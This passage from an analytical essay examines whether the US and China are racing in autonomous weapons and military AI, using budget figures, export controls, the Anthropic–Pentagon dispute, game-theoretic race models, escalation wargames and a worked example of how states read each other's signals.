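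He still held this view in October 2025, when he told Rodriguez that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the defence budget and was "not even a priority". He instead described a competition to adopt AI. American and Chinese companies have roughly similar technology, perhaps six to 12 months apart, while the US military may be five or even ten years behind the companies. A small technical lead therefore matters little, and the advantage goes to the military that works out how to use the technology.

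The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 42 percent more than the previous year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That increase would be far above Wallace's threshold and seems to contradict him. But $350 billion of the request depended on reconciliation (DefenseScoop, 2026). Without that money, the increase would be only about 9 percent, and less after inflation.

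The huge increase requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is also less dramatic than it looks. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combined all unmanned efforts for the first time, so some of the increase is existing work moved under a new heading. Even the full amount, about $55 billion, would be less than 4 percent of the total request, and Congress looks unlikely to approve most of it.

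A better objection to Scharre is that spending is a poor measure of competition in cheap weapons. Two million drones at $500 each cost $1 billion, about a thousandth of the American defence budget, and software costs almost nothing to copy. Two states could therefore build autonomous weapons rapidly in response to each other without coming near Wallace's threshold. Scharre partly accepts this, since he warns of an "arms race in speed" in which each side automates more of its decisions to keep up with the other and neither ends up ahead.

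Wallace's test also requires figures from both sides, and China publishes none for autonomous weapons. American officials do cite competitors as a reason to move faster, which would meet looser definitions of an arms race if China is doing the same. For now, adoption competition is the safer description. It also suggests that the two-by-two game exaggerates how quickly a state can change course. A government that decides to accelerate may wait years for the military benefit if its army is slow to adopt what it buys.

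### Hindering the rival

In the two-by-two game, a state cannot slow its rival down, but great powers often try to. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though it has changed the rules several times since. In January 2025 it added controls on some laboratory instruments that biotechnology researchers use to analyse cells and proteins.

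Export controls can make restraint safer for the state that imposes them. If they keep the rival from getting far ahead, S is less bad and the state needs less trust to hold back. But the rival may see the controls as proof of hostility. Richardson's equations can show both effects. In the stable case above, each state's spending settles at $10 billion. Suppose the first state's controls make arming more costly for the second, which raises b from 0.3 to 0.4. If nothing else changes, the first state's spending settles at $7.5 billion and the second's at $6.25 billion. But if resentment also raises h from 1 to 3, they settle at $12.5 billion and $13.75 billion. With these numbers, both states end up spending more than before whenever the controls more than double h.

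In the TNO model, technology controls alone had little effect. Denying the rising state components and skilled researchers reduced races only from 40 to 35 percent of runs, and left the leader's overall chance of winning almost unchanged. In practice, parts also get past the controls. Wilmes mentions Dutch chips found in Iranian drones that Russia used in Ukraine, and Russia's Lancet drone carries an Nvidia computer despite Western sanctions. Controls on the most powerful chips may slow the training of large AI models, but a drone can recognise trucks with a much cheaper processor.

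Biotechnology controls are even harder to confine to military programmes. The same instruments help researchers develop medicines, so a control strict enough to slow a military programme would also hurt hospitals and drug companies. No state is known to have a working genetic enhancement, so the United States would also be provoking China over an advantage that may never exist.

### Pressures at home

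Both the game and the equations treat a state as a single decision-maker. In practice, a weapons programme has domestic supporters and opponents, some of whom care little about the rival. In Richardson's terms, domestic supporters raise g. This matters for arms control because a rival's restraint does not reduce g.

In the United States, much of the recent pressure to accelerate has come from senior leaders. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised an "AI-first" force, and in June President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI. When Pete Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said the military needed "both quality and quantity", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command would add a four-star officer with a professional interest in larger budgets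 for autonomy. The army, navy and air force may resist it, but they are likely to keep most of the money and buying power for now, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Bureaucracy has been effective at slowing weapons programmes, often unintentionally. The Pentagon announced its Replicator drone programme in 2023 to counter China. By 2025, according to Defense One (2026), the programme was struggling because it had no permanent home or steady funding, and members of Congress were criticising its slow progress. This kind of delay looks like restraint from outside, but it ends as soon as someone fixes the procurement system.

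Deliberate safeguards look weaker. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the projects said the requirements were not in line with the department's principles for responsible AI, and those on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Some commanders are still cautious. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that people must be confident AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be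 delivered", the Associated Press reported.

Companies can push states toward autonomous weapons or hold them back. Many want to sell such weapons, but in 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The company said AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

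When talks failed in February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government had previously used that label for foreign adversaries. Hegseth acted under two laws, and the courts have so far split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "illegal and baseless", finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026)).

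On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use. The judges thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

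Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. The court had not decided as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

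AI companies face a similar game to states. A company that is alone in refusing military work may lose the business to a competitor without stopping the weapon from being built, and the designation makes refusing alone much more expensive. Anthropic says it has already lost billions of dollars in business. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, told the appeals court that the ruling would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also argued that it could deprive the United States of advanced AI while it competes with China, and noted the Pentagon's continued interest in using Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity. If they are right, punishing a company for holding back could make American military AI both slower to develop and less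 safe.

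## Accidents and escalation as reasons to hold back

A government might share Anthropic's worry that AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons but field them anyway, because testing takes time and its rival may be testing less. It would get the weapons sooner, but with more faults. The models described so far don't include this choice. But if accidents are bad enough, they could give a state a reason to hold back even when it doesn't trust its rival.

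### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first transformative AI, but the model also fits other races with a large prize for finishing first. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins and builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

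A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, the teams are close in capability and cutting safety can easily decide the race.

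Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se, because winning gives the team s on average while losing to an equally careful rival gives it s(1 − e). But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

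s = µ / (en),

with a maximum of 1. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with µ = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so a disaster is as likely as not. A third equally hostile team would raise the risk to 67 percent. If the two enemies halved their enmity instead, both would choose total safety.

### When learning about a rival raises the risk

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins, but its lead, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would rather let the leader win if that is worth at least as much to it as overtaking, which means (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the second team won't try to overtake it, s = Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead accepts a 50 percent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1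 ahead accepts a 90 percent risk.

There is also a case in between, in which each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then afford to be careful, while weak ones take more risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Racers, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racers, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
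| Three racers, e = 1, µ = 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two racers, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when competitors know nothing about themselves or their rivals. Knowing about rivals as well as oneself is riskier than knowing only about oneself when the competitors are bitter enemies, but it is safer in the last row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less.

These results depend on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Two states choose their safety levels as before, but a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 62 percent if m is 5 and 88 percent if m is 20. If m is extremely large, the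 leader always wins, as in the older model.

Risk generally rises with m, because cutting safety then improves a state's chance of winning by more. If states learn each other's capabilities and find that they are far apart, they compete less, because a little extra speed is unlikely to change the result, but if they find that they are close, both cut safety sharply. In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the reduction in competition was the stronger effect when m was below about 6, so knowing each other's capabilities was safer than each state knowing only its own, but it was more dangerous when m was above that level.

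Information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up, as two Cold War races suggest. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. In the satellite race, information sped things up. When the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans learned that they were a close second and revived a delayed satellite project.

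These cases show states speeding up, but they provide little evidence about whether the states gave up safety to do it. The missile case also fits the model poorly after 1961. The Americans knew by then that they were far ahead, yet they had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and American spending was rising fast. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but the United States went on to test one in 1945 after his colleagues' calculations showed that this was improbable. However, the United States had entered the war in December 1941, which could explain the hurry without any change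 in m.

For autonomous weapons, m is probably low, because rivals can copy drone hardware so quickly that skipping tests would give a state only a short lead. But a state's choice depends on what its leaders believe. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) argued that exaggerated forecasts of this kind had too much influence on the debate. A leader who believed Putin's claim would accept far more accidents than the technology justified.

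When one army finishes its weapons first, the other still fields its own, and either side's can go wrong. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome in their model too, the risk of disaster rose regardless of what the states knew about each other. Each state's caution then slows it down just as much but gives it less control over whether a disaster happens.

### Adding a shared disaster to the two-by-two game

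The prisoner's dilemma described earlier had payoffs of T = 5 (accelerating alone), R = 3 (both restraining), P = 1 (both accelerating) and S = 0 (restraining alone). Now suppose that each state that accelerates creates an independent 10 percent chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 25.

If one state accelerates, each side loses 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 on average. If both do, the chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent, and each side loses 0.19 × 25 = 4.75 on average, since a second disaster adds no further loss. If B restrains, A still gets 3 by restraining (R), but its payoff from accelerating (T) falls to 2.5. If B accelerates, A's payoff falls to −2.5 if it restrains (S) and to −3.75 if it accelerates too (P). A should therefore restrain whatever B does, even if it doesn't trust B.

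The table shows how the result changes with the size and source of the danger.

| Danger | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% from each racer, loss of 15 | 3.5 | 3 | −1.85 | −1.5 | Chicken |
| 10% from each racer, loss of 25 | 2.5 | 3 | −3.75 | −2.5 | Harmony |
| 10% in total, with one racer or two, loss of 25 | 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | −2.5 | Stag hunt |
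| 2% with one racer, 19% with two, loss of 25 | 4.5 | 3 | −3.75 | −0.5 | Chicken |

With a loss of 15, A does better to accelerate if B restrains (3.5 against 3) but to restrain if B accelerates (−1.5 against −1.85), which makes this a game of chicken. With independent risks of 10 percent, the same is true for any loss between about 11 and 20. Below that range the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and above it each side does better to restrain whatever the other does.

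In the stag hunt, a second racer adds no danger. If B accelerates, the chance of disaster is 10 percent whatever A does, so A does better to accelerate too, for a payoff of −1.5 instead of −2.5. A should therefore hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will. The disaster is as large as in the harmony case, but A can no longer make it less likely by holding back alone.

In the last row, by contrast, most of the danger comes from the interaction between two racers. Two fleets of autonomous weapons might provoke each other in ways that one fleet facing human crews would not. A state can then remove most of the danger by holding back alone, which gives it a good reason to do so if its rival is certain to accelerate. But accelerating alone is also fairly safe, so fear of disaster doesn't produce mutual restraint.

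### Why a race to superintelligence might be self-defeating

Several recent papers apply this kind of reasoning to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They don't defend this assumption, but argue that if it is true, racing is extremely dangerous for the winner as well as the loser.

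An AI system that could defeat a nuclear-armed rival would give that rival a reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. An advantage that large would also require very rapid progress, leaving developers little time to work out how to control the system. If they did control it, they could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, so an American victory might end American democracy. If these arguments are right, the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

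Their own example shows how much this depends on beliefs about the rival. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. A government concerned with its own survival would then race, because racing carries the smaller risk. If it could lower the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, perhaps through inspections, it would do better to hold back.

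Katzke and Futerman also give a table of payoffs, but as printed it makes cooperation best whatever the rival does, which contradicts their description. Two of the numbers are probably swapped. If they are switched back, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, and a state needs to be only 11 percent sure that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. This supports their claim that inspections could be far from perfect, but they chose the payoffs as an illustration. They also assume that states want security more than dominance. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals might accept a 10 percent risk of ruin even if nobody else was racing, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

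Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to hold back. In their model, two states each choose to pause, which is safe, or to race, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophic loss of control if that state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology, the model implies that a state should pause as long as its rival does if C is above about 0.8. If C is above about 2.2, the state should pause even if its rival races.

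With less uncertainty, a small lead is more likely to decide the race, and the thresholds rise to 1.6 and 8.9. If one state is ahead, it might pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other might race because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues admit that there is currently little room for a pause, but they argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. As evidence, they cite polls, open letters from scientists, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Public alarm has clearly grown, but that doesn't show how much weight leaders in Washington or Beijing give to the risk of a catastrophe.

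*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a race to artificial general intelligence. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice is to sabotage the other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse. The two sides might have reason to cooperate only when the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

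### How far the argument carries over to weapons

The argument is much weaker for autonomous weapons. A faulty drone might kill dozens of people, but it would not threaten the survival of the state that launched it. But the gains are also smaller, because no drone is likely to give one great power complete dominance over another. A smaller disaster could therefore outweigh them. Katzke and Futerman leave military drones to separate agreements.

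The argument for holding back to avoid a shared disaster is weaker still for human enhancement, because the harm from a bad drug or implant falls mainly on the soldiers who receive it. That harm can be a good reason for restraint, as it was for Germany with Pervitin, but each state can avoid it by protecting its own troops, whatever its rival does.

War between great powers is the one disaster from autonomous weapons that might be large enough to outweigh the gain from accelerating. In the example, a state gains 2 by accelerating against a restrained rival. If war would mean a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of war cancels that gain. If the rival is also accelerating, a rise of 0.1 points is enough. Nobody can measure such small changes in the chance of war, and a government that thought autonomous weapons would deter an attack could use the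 same arithmetic to justify building them. Whether these weapons make war more or less likely therefore matters a great deal.

### Whether autonomous weapons make war more likely

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, uses a game in which major powers confront each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving a state's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits. These effects are not guaranteed, but each one that occurs would slightly increase the incentive for America's competitors to use force.

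Suppose, for illustration, that a great power values control of a smaller neighbour at 100, thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning a war and expects the war to cause it losses worth 50. Attacking would leave it 10 worse off on average (0.4 × 100 − 50). If autonomous weapons raised its chance of winning to 55 percent, it would gain 5 on average. It would also gain 5 if they instead reduced its expected losses to 35. If instead the political value of victory rose, making it worth 130, the great power would gain 2.

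Once the other side has the weapons too, its defences might bring the attacker's chance of winning back down to 40 percent, though the war could still cost less to fight than before. But if cheap drones help defenders most, as they may have done in Ukraine, the attacker's chance could fall well below 40 percent and war would become less likely.

The dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chance of success and make mobilisation cheaper, rather than to make fighting cheaper. Rivals would then more readily believe that American forces would defend a threatened country. This is sensible if the rival is planning an attack. But forces that can mobilise quickly and win can also attack, so they could create a security dilemma with a rival that has no such plans.

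The RAND study also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the common fear that people will support more wars if machines do the fighting, but the study covers only one scenario, and Russians may not answer questions about war frankly. The study, a dissertation submitted in August 2023, also predates most use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine.

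In an earlier wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players did not intend, RAND reported in 2020. When machines respond to each other within seconds, people have little time to notice a mistake, and faster nuclear decisions raise the same worry. The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to show resolve. That makes sense in a game of chicken, because a commander who has handed the decision to a machine can no longer easily back down, but it is dangerous if both sides do it.

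RAND called this work exploratory, and one wargame can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it would happen. Its researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. AI has since become far better at interpreting language, but a drone that carries only a small computer for recognising vehicles would still miss a signal that its target was trying to back down.

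### When losing a machine cools a crisis

Removing people from weapons could also make crises easier to contain. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said that having someone on board would have made "a big, big difference."

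Crises like these differ in many ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the idea in seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. The fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a plane whose four crew members had died. The scenarios were otherwise the same.

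None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, this split would have had only a 1 in 35 chance of occurring. The players who lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Those who lost a drone still proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force, because they worried that doing nothing would invite another attack. Two of the teams that lost a crew were also willing to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

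Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, which suggests that deaths do not explain the whole difference. But all the participants were American, and most of their decisions concerned a dispute that did not threaten the United States itself. Civilian leaders facing an angry public might respond differently.

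A milder response to each incident doesn't necessarily make war less likely overall. States are more willing to send drones than crews into dangerous places, and Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players were also more willing to shoot drones down. Suppose each crewed flight has a 1 percent chance of starting a serious fight and each drone flight has a 0.2 percent chance. A state that replaced 10 crewed flights with 50 drone flights would face about the same danger as before, and more drone flights would increase it. The real figures are unknown. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes Lin-Greenberg's later argument that drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder". These give states more ways to respond without going to war, but also more ways to start a confrontation.

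The aircraft in these experiments were also unarmed, remotely controlled drones, and the teams were deciding how to respond to the loss of their own machine. An autonomous weapon that mistook a rival's destroyer for its intended target could instead kill the sailors on board. The government that launched it could call the strike a malfunction, perhaps truthfully, but the rival would have to decide whether to believe that, possibly while more of the same weapons were still in the air.

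## How states judge whether a rival will hold back

States have to guess each other's intentions both when they decide which weapons to build and, much later, when one state's malfunctioning drone kills another's sailors. In a stag hunt, a state should hold back only if the probability p that its rival will also hold back is high enough. With the payoffs used earlier, the threshold was one half. Officials cannot measure p, so they often begin with a theory about what kind of state the rival is.

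### Robert Work's argument about authoritarian states

Robert Work offered one such theory in December 2015, while he was US deputy secretary of defence, in a speech that CNAS published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). Authoritarian governments, he suggested, think of people as the weak link in a military system and "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His argument has four steps:

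1. Authoritarian governments do not trust their own people.
2. A government that does not trust its people will prefer weapons that work without them.
3. China and Russia have authoritarian governments.
4. Therefore, China and Russia will move towards fully automated weapons.

Work did not state the third step, but much of the speech was about competition with Russia and China. He called the conclusion a hypothesis, then said he knew it was true because the Soviet Union had planned its forces in exactly this way. He thought the United States should instead use machines to make its people more effective.

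He also said that America's adversaries were already pursuing human enhancement, and that "it scares the crap out of us", while Washington had yet to debate whether to do the same. He gave no evidence, and there is still little public evidence about China. His two claims are also somewhat at odds, because a government that sees its soldiers as the weak link might replace them, whereas investing in improving them presumably means it expects to go on using them. A government could do both, for example by automating its air defences and giving drugs to its infantry, but then an outsider couldn't predict from its distrust of people where it would choose automation and where enhancement.

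If the first argument is right, p is close to zero and the United States can do little to raise it, because the rival's choice follows from its form of government. Trying to reassure the rival would therefore be futile. This strong conclusion depends mostly on the argument's second step.

### Testing the argument

Work's main evidence was the Soviet plan for a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network that links sensors to accurate long-range weapons so that an army can hit targets soon after finding them. Work said the Soviets meant to automate it completely. But his own account of the Cold War suggests another motive for the plan, which was to match American precision weapons. The United States had shown these weapons, which the Soviets called by the same term, in a 1977 demonstration called Assault Breaker. The Soviets held a large exercise based on what they thought the technology could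 do. Within five years, the head of their general staff had concluded that such weapons could stop a Soviet advance as effectively as tactical nuclear weapons. Planners who believed this had good reason to want a very fast system of their own, whether or not they trusted their soldiers.

Work also quoted Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, as saying that Russia might soon create "a fully roboticized unit" able to conduct operations independently. The quotation shows that a senior Russian officer was interested in full automation, but not why. Since then, Ukraine has announced the capture of a position by machines alone, while Russia has continued to send large numbers of infantry into its attacks. A government that puts little trust in its soldiers may still use them because they are cheap.

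Chinese military writing supports Work's conclusion better than it supports his reasoning. Elsa Kania, the analyst who later doubted American claims about Chinese super-soldiers, reported in 2017 that some Chinese military thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", when people could no longer keep up with machines' decisions. An army that believes this may well automate, but its reason would be speed, which American officials also cite. Zhang Shibo, the retired general who wrote about linking soldiers to computers, was looking for a way to keep people useful.

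Distrust can also make a ruler wary of machines. A dictator who fears a coup may like that a drone can't refuse an order to fire, but a disloyal engineer or a foreign hacker could take control of its software. A ruler who wants to approve every important strike personally has even less reason to want a weapon that chooses its own targets while out of radio contact. Even the Soviet Union relied on an officer, Stanislav Petrov, to judge its satellites' warnings in 1983.

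Democracies have automated where they saw a military advantage. An Israeli company built Harpy, and Work praised Israel's Iron Dome, a missile-defence system that calculates by itself which incoming rockets will land on empty ground and can be ignored. In a November 2026 memo on its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, the Pentagon gave the planners four days to send the armed services instructions on careers in robotics. Vincent reports that, under the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

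A defender of Work could reply that democracies automate less completely because companies, courts and voters constrain their governments. The dispute with Anthropic partly supports this, though the government won the more recent ruling. But the reply concerns how easily a government can act on its wishes, while Work's argument was about what authoritarian governments want. Regime type is probably a better guide to how much outsiders will learn about a weapons programme than to whether the programme exists.

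### The same reasoning in American policy

American policy now contains a similar forecast, though not the theory about dictators. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI as one reason American forces may have to adopt fully autonomous systems, according to the Bloomberg report on NDTV. The doctrine describes a shift from current systems, in which a human initiates each action (human in the loop), to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (human on the loop).

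The doctrine also warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds them responsible for following the law of war. It says AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply any. Although the document is unclassified, the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. A foreign government therefore has to judge the doctrine from press reports, unless its intelligence services have obtained a copy.

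When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx does both in automatic mode, so the statement is accurate only if Phalanx doesn't count as AI. An official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* and said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator had always been in the loop when the military used autonomous capabilities. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean a human in the loop. A Chinese or Russian analyst who compared the statement with the directive would have reason to discount both.

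In a June 2026 presidential memorandum, the White House accused America's competitors of using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It named no country and gave no example, though the memorandum called for a classified annex that might contain examples. The White House aimed for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that.

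Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon revised it in 2023. As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline for a new revision, the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. It may have missed the deadline or issued the revision quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can be sure of.

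The memorandum hints at what a new version might require. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster but also to keep the systems "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Read strictly, this could rule out drones that nobody can contact after launch, which are the ones that best resist jamming. The memorandum doesn't explain how the Pentagon should resolve this conflict.

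American politicians and experts disagree about how much the revision matters. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that the discussion had to include what adversaries were doing, because the United States would have to respond to their new capabilities. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update for the Biden administration, was less concerned because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he still wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

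### How a forecast can make itself true

Suppose the United States and China are in a stag hunt and each thinks there is a 60 percent chance the other will hold back. Both estimates are above the threshold of one half, so both states hold back. Then Chinese planners learn that American doctrine allows for the possibility that Chinese progress may force the United States to adopt fully autonomous weapons. They lower their estimate to 45 percent and start building. American planners see the new Chinese weapons, conclude that the doctrine was right, and build their own. Both states end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 3, and each can cite the other's weapons as proof that its forecast was correct.

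The forecasts do reach the other side. *Bloomberg*, a Russian news item on Mail.ru, relayed the line about adversaries' AI, the warning about over-reliance, and Bloomberg's view that the new principles show the Pentagon is hurrying to adopt the technology. The item doesn't show how Russian planners interpreted the doctrine, but they could have learned about it from public news.

Some forecasts of a rival's buildup would come true whatever the forecasting state did. Russia has to get its drones past Ukrainian jamming, so it would probably want more autonomy regardless of American doctrine. In Richardson's terms, this pressure belongs in g, the part of a state's buildup that does not depend on its rival's arms. Once both sides are building, it is hard to tell a state that would always have accelerated from one that accelerated out of fear. American officials who see autonomy spreading in Russian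 drones could take this as support for Work's theory when the cause is the war in Ukraine.

Two ordinary habits of defence planning make the problem worse. One is preparing for what a rival could do rather than what it intends to do. Work said he built the American defence programme this way, and it makes sense for tanks or warships, because a rival needs years to build them. But a drone that waits for a person's approval today might attack without it after a software update. A planner who looks only at capabilities therefore has to treat every drone with good recognition software as an autonomous weapon, which amounts to setting p at zero.

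The other habit is secrecy. Work wanted to reveal some American capabilities to deter rivals, conceal others for use in war, and leave competitors wondering "what's behind the black curtain". This may well deter an attack, but it also encourages the rival to imagine weapons that don't exist and build something to match them.

### What words and actions reveal

A state that wants its rival to expect restraint has to send a signal the rival will believe. Suppose the rival is either a restrainer, which will hold back, or a cheater, which will promise to hold back and then accelerate. Let a be the chance that a restrainer would send a given signal and b the chance that a cheater would. An observer who starts with belief p and sees the signal should change it to

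new p = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rival is a restrainer. Out of 100 such rivals, 40 would be restrainers and 60 would be cheaters. If 90 percent of restrainers and 80 percent of cheaters would publicly promise to keep humans in control, 36 restrainers and 48 cheaters would make the promise. A state that makes it therefore has a 36 in 84 chance, or 43 percent, of being a restrainer. Now suppose that 60 percent of restrainers would take some other action but only 10 percent of cheaters would, because cheaters would lose too much by it. Then 24 restrainers and 6 cheaters would take it, so seeing a rival do so should raise the observer's estimate to 80 percent.

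| Signal | Restrainers who send it | Cheaters who send it | Belief if sent | Belief if not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
| Costly act | 60% | 10% | 80% | 23% |

If the observer needs to be 50 percent sure that its rival will hold back, it accelerates after the promise but holds back after the costly act. The act would be enough even in the harsher version of the stag hunt, where being left behind is so dangerous that a state needs to be 75 percent sure. Four promises would raise the observer's belief to 52 percent if each were separate evidence, but a government willing to bluff once will usually bluff again, so repeating the promise helps little.

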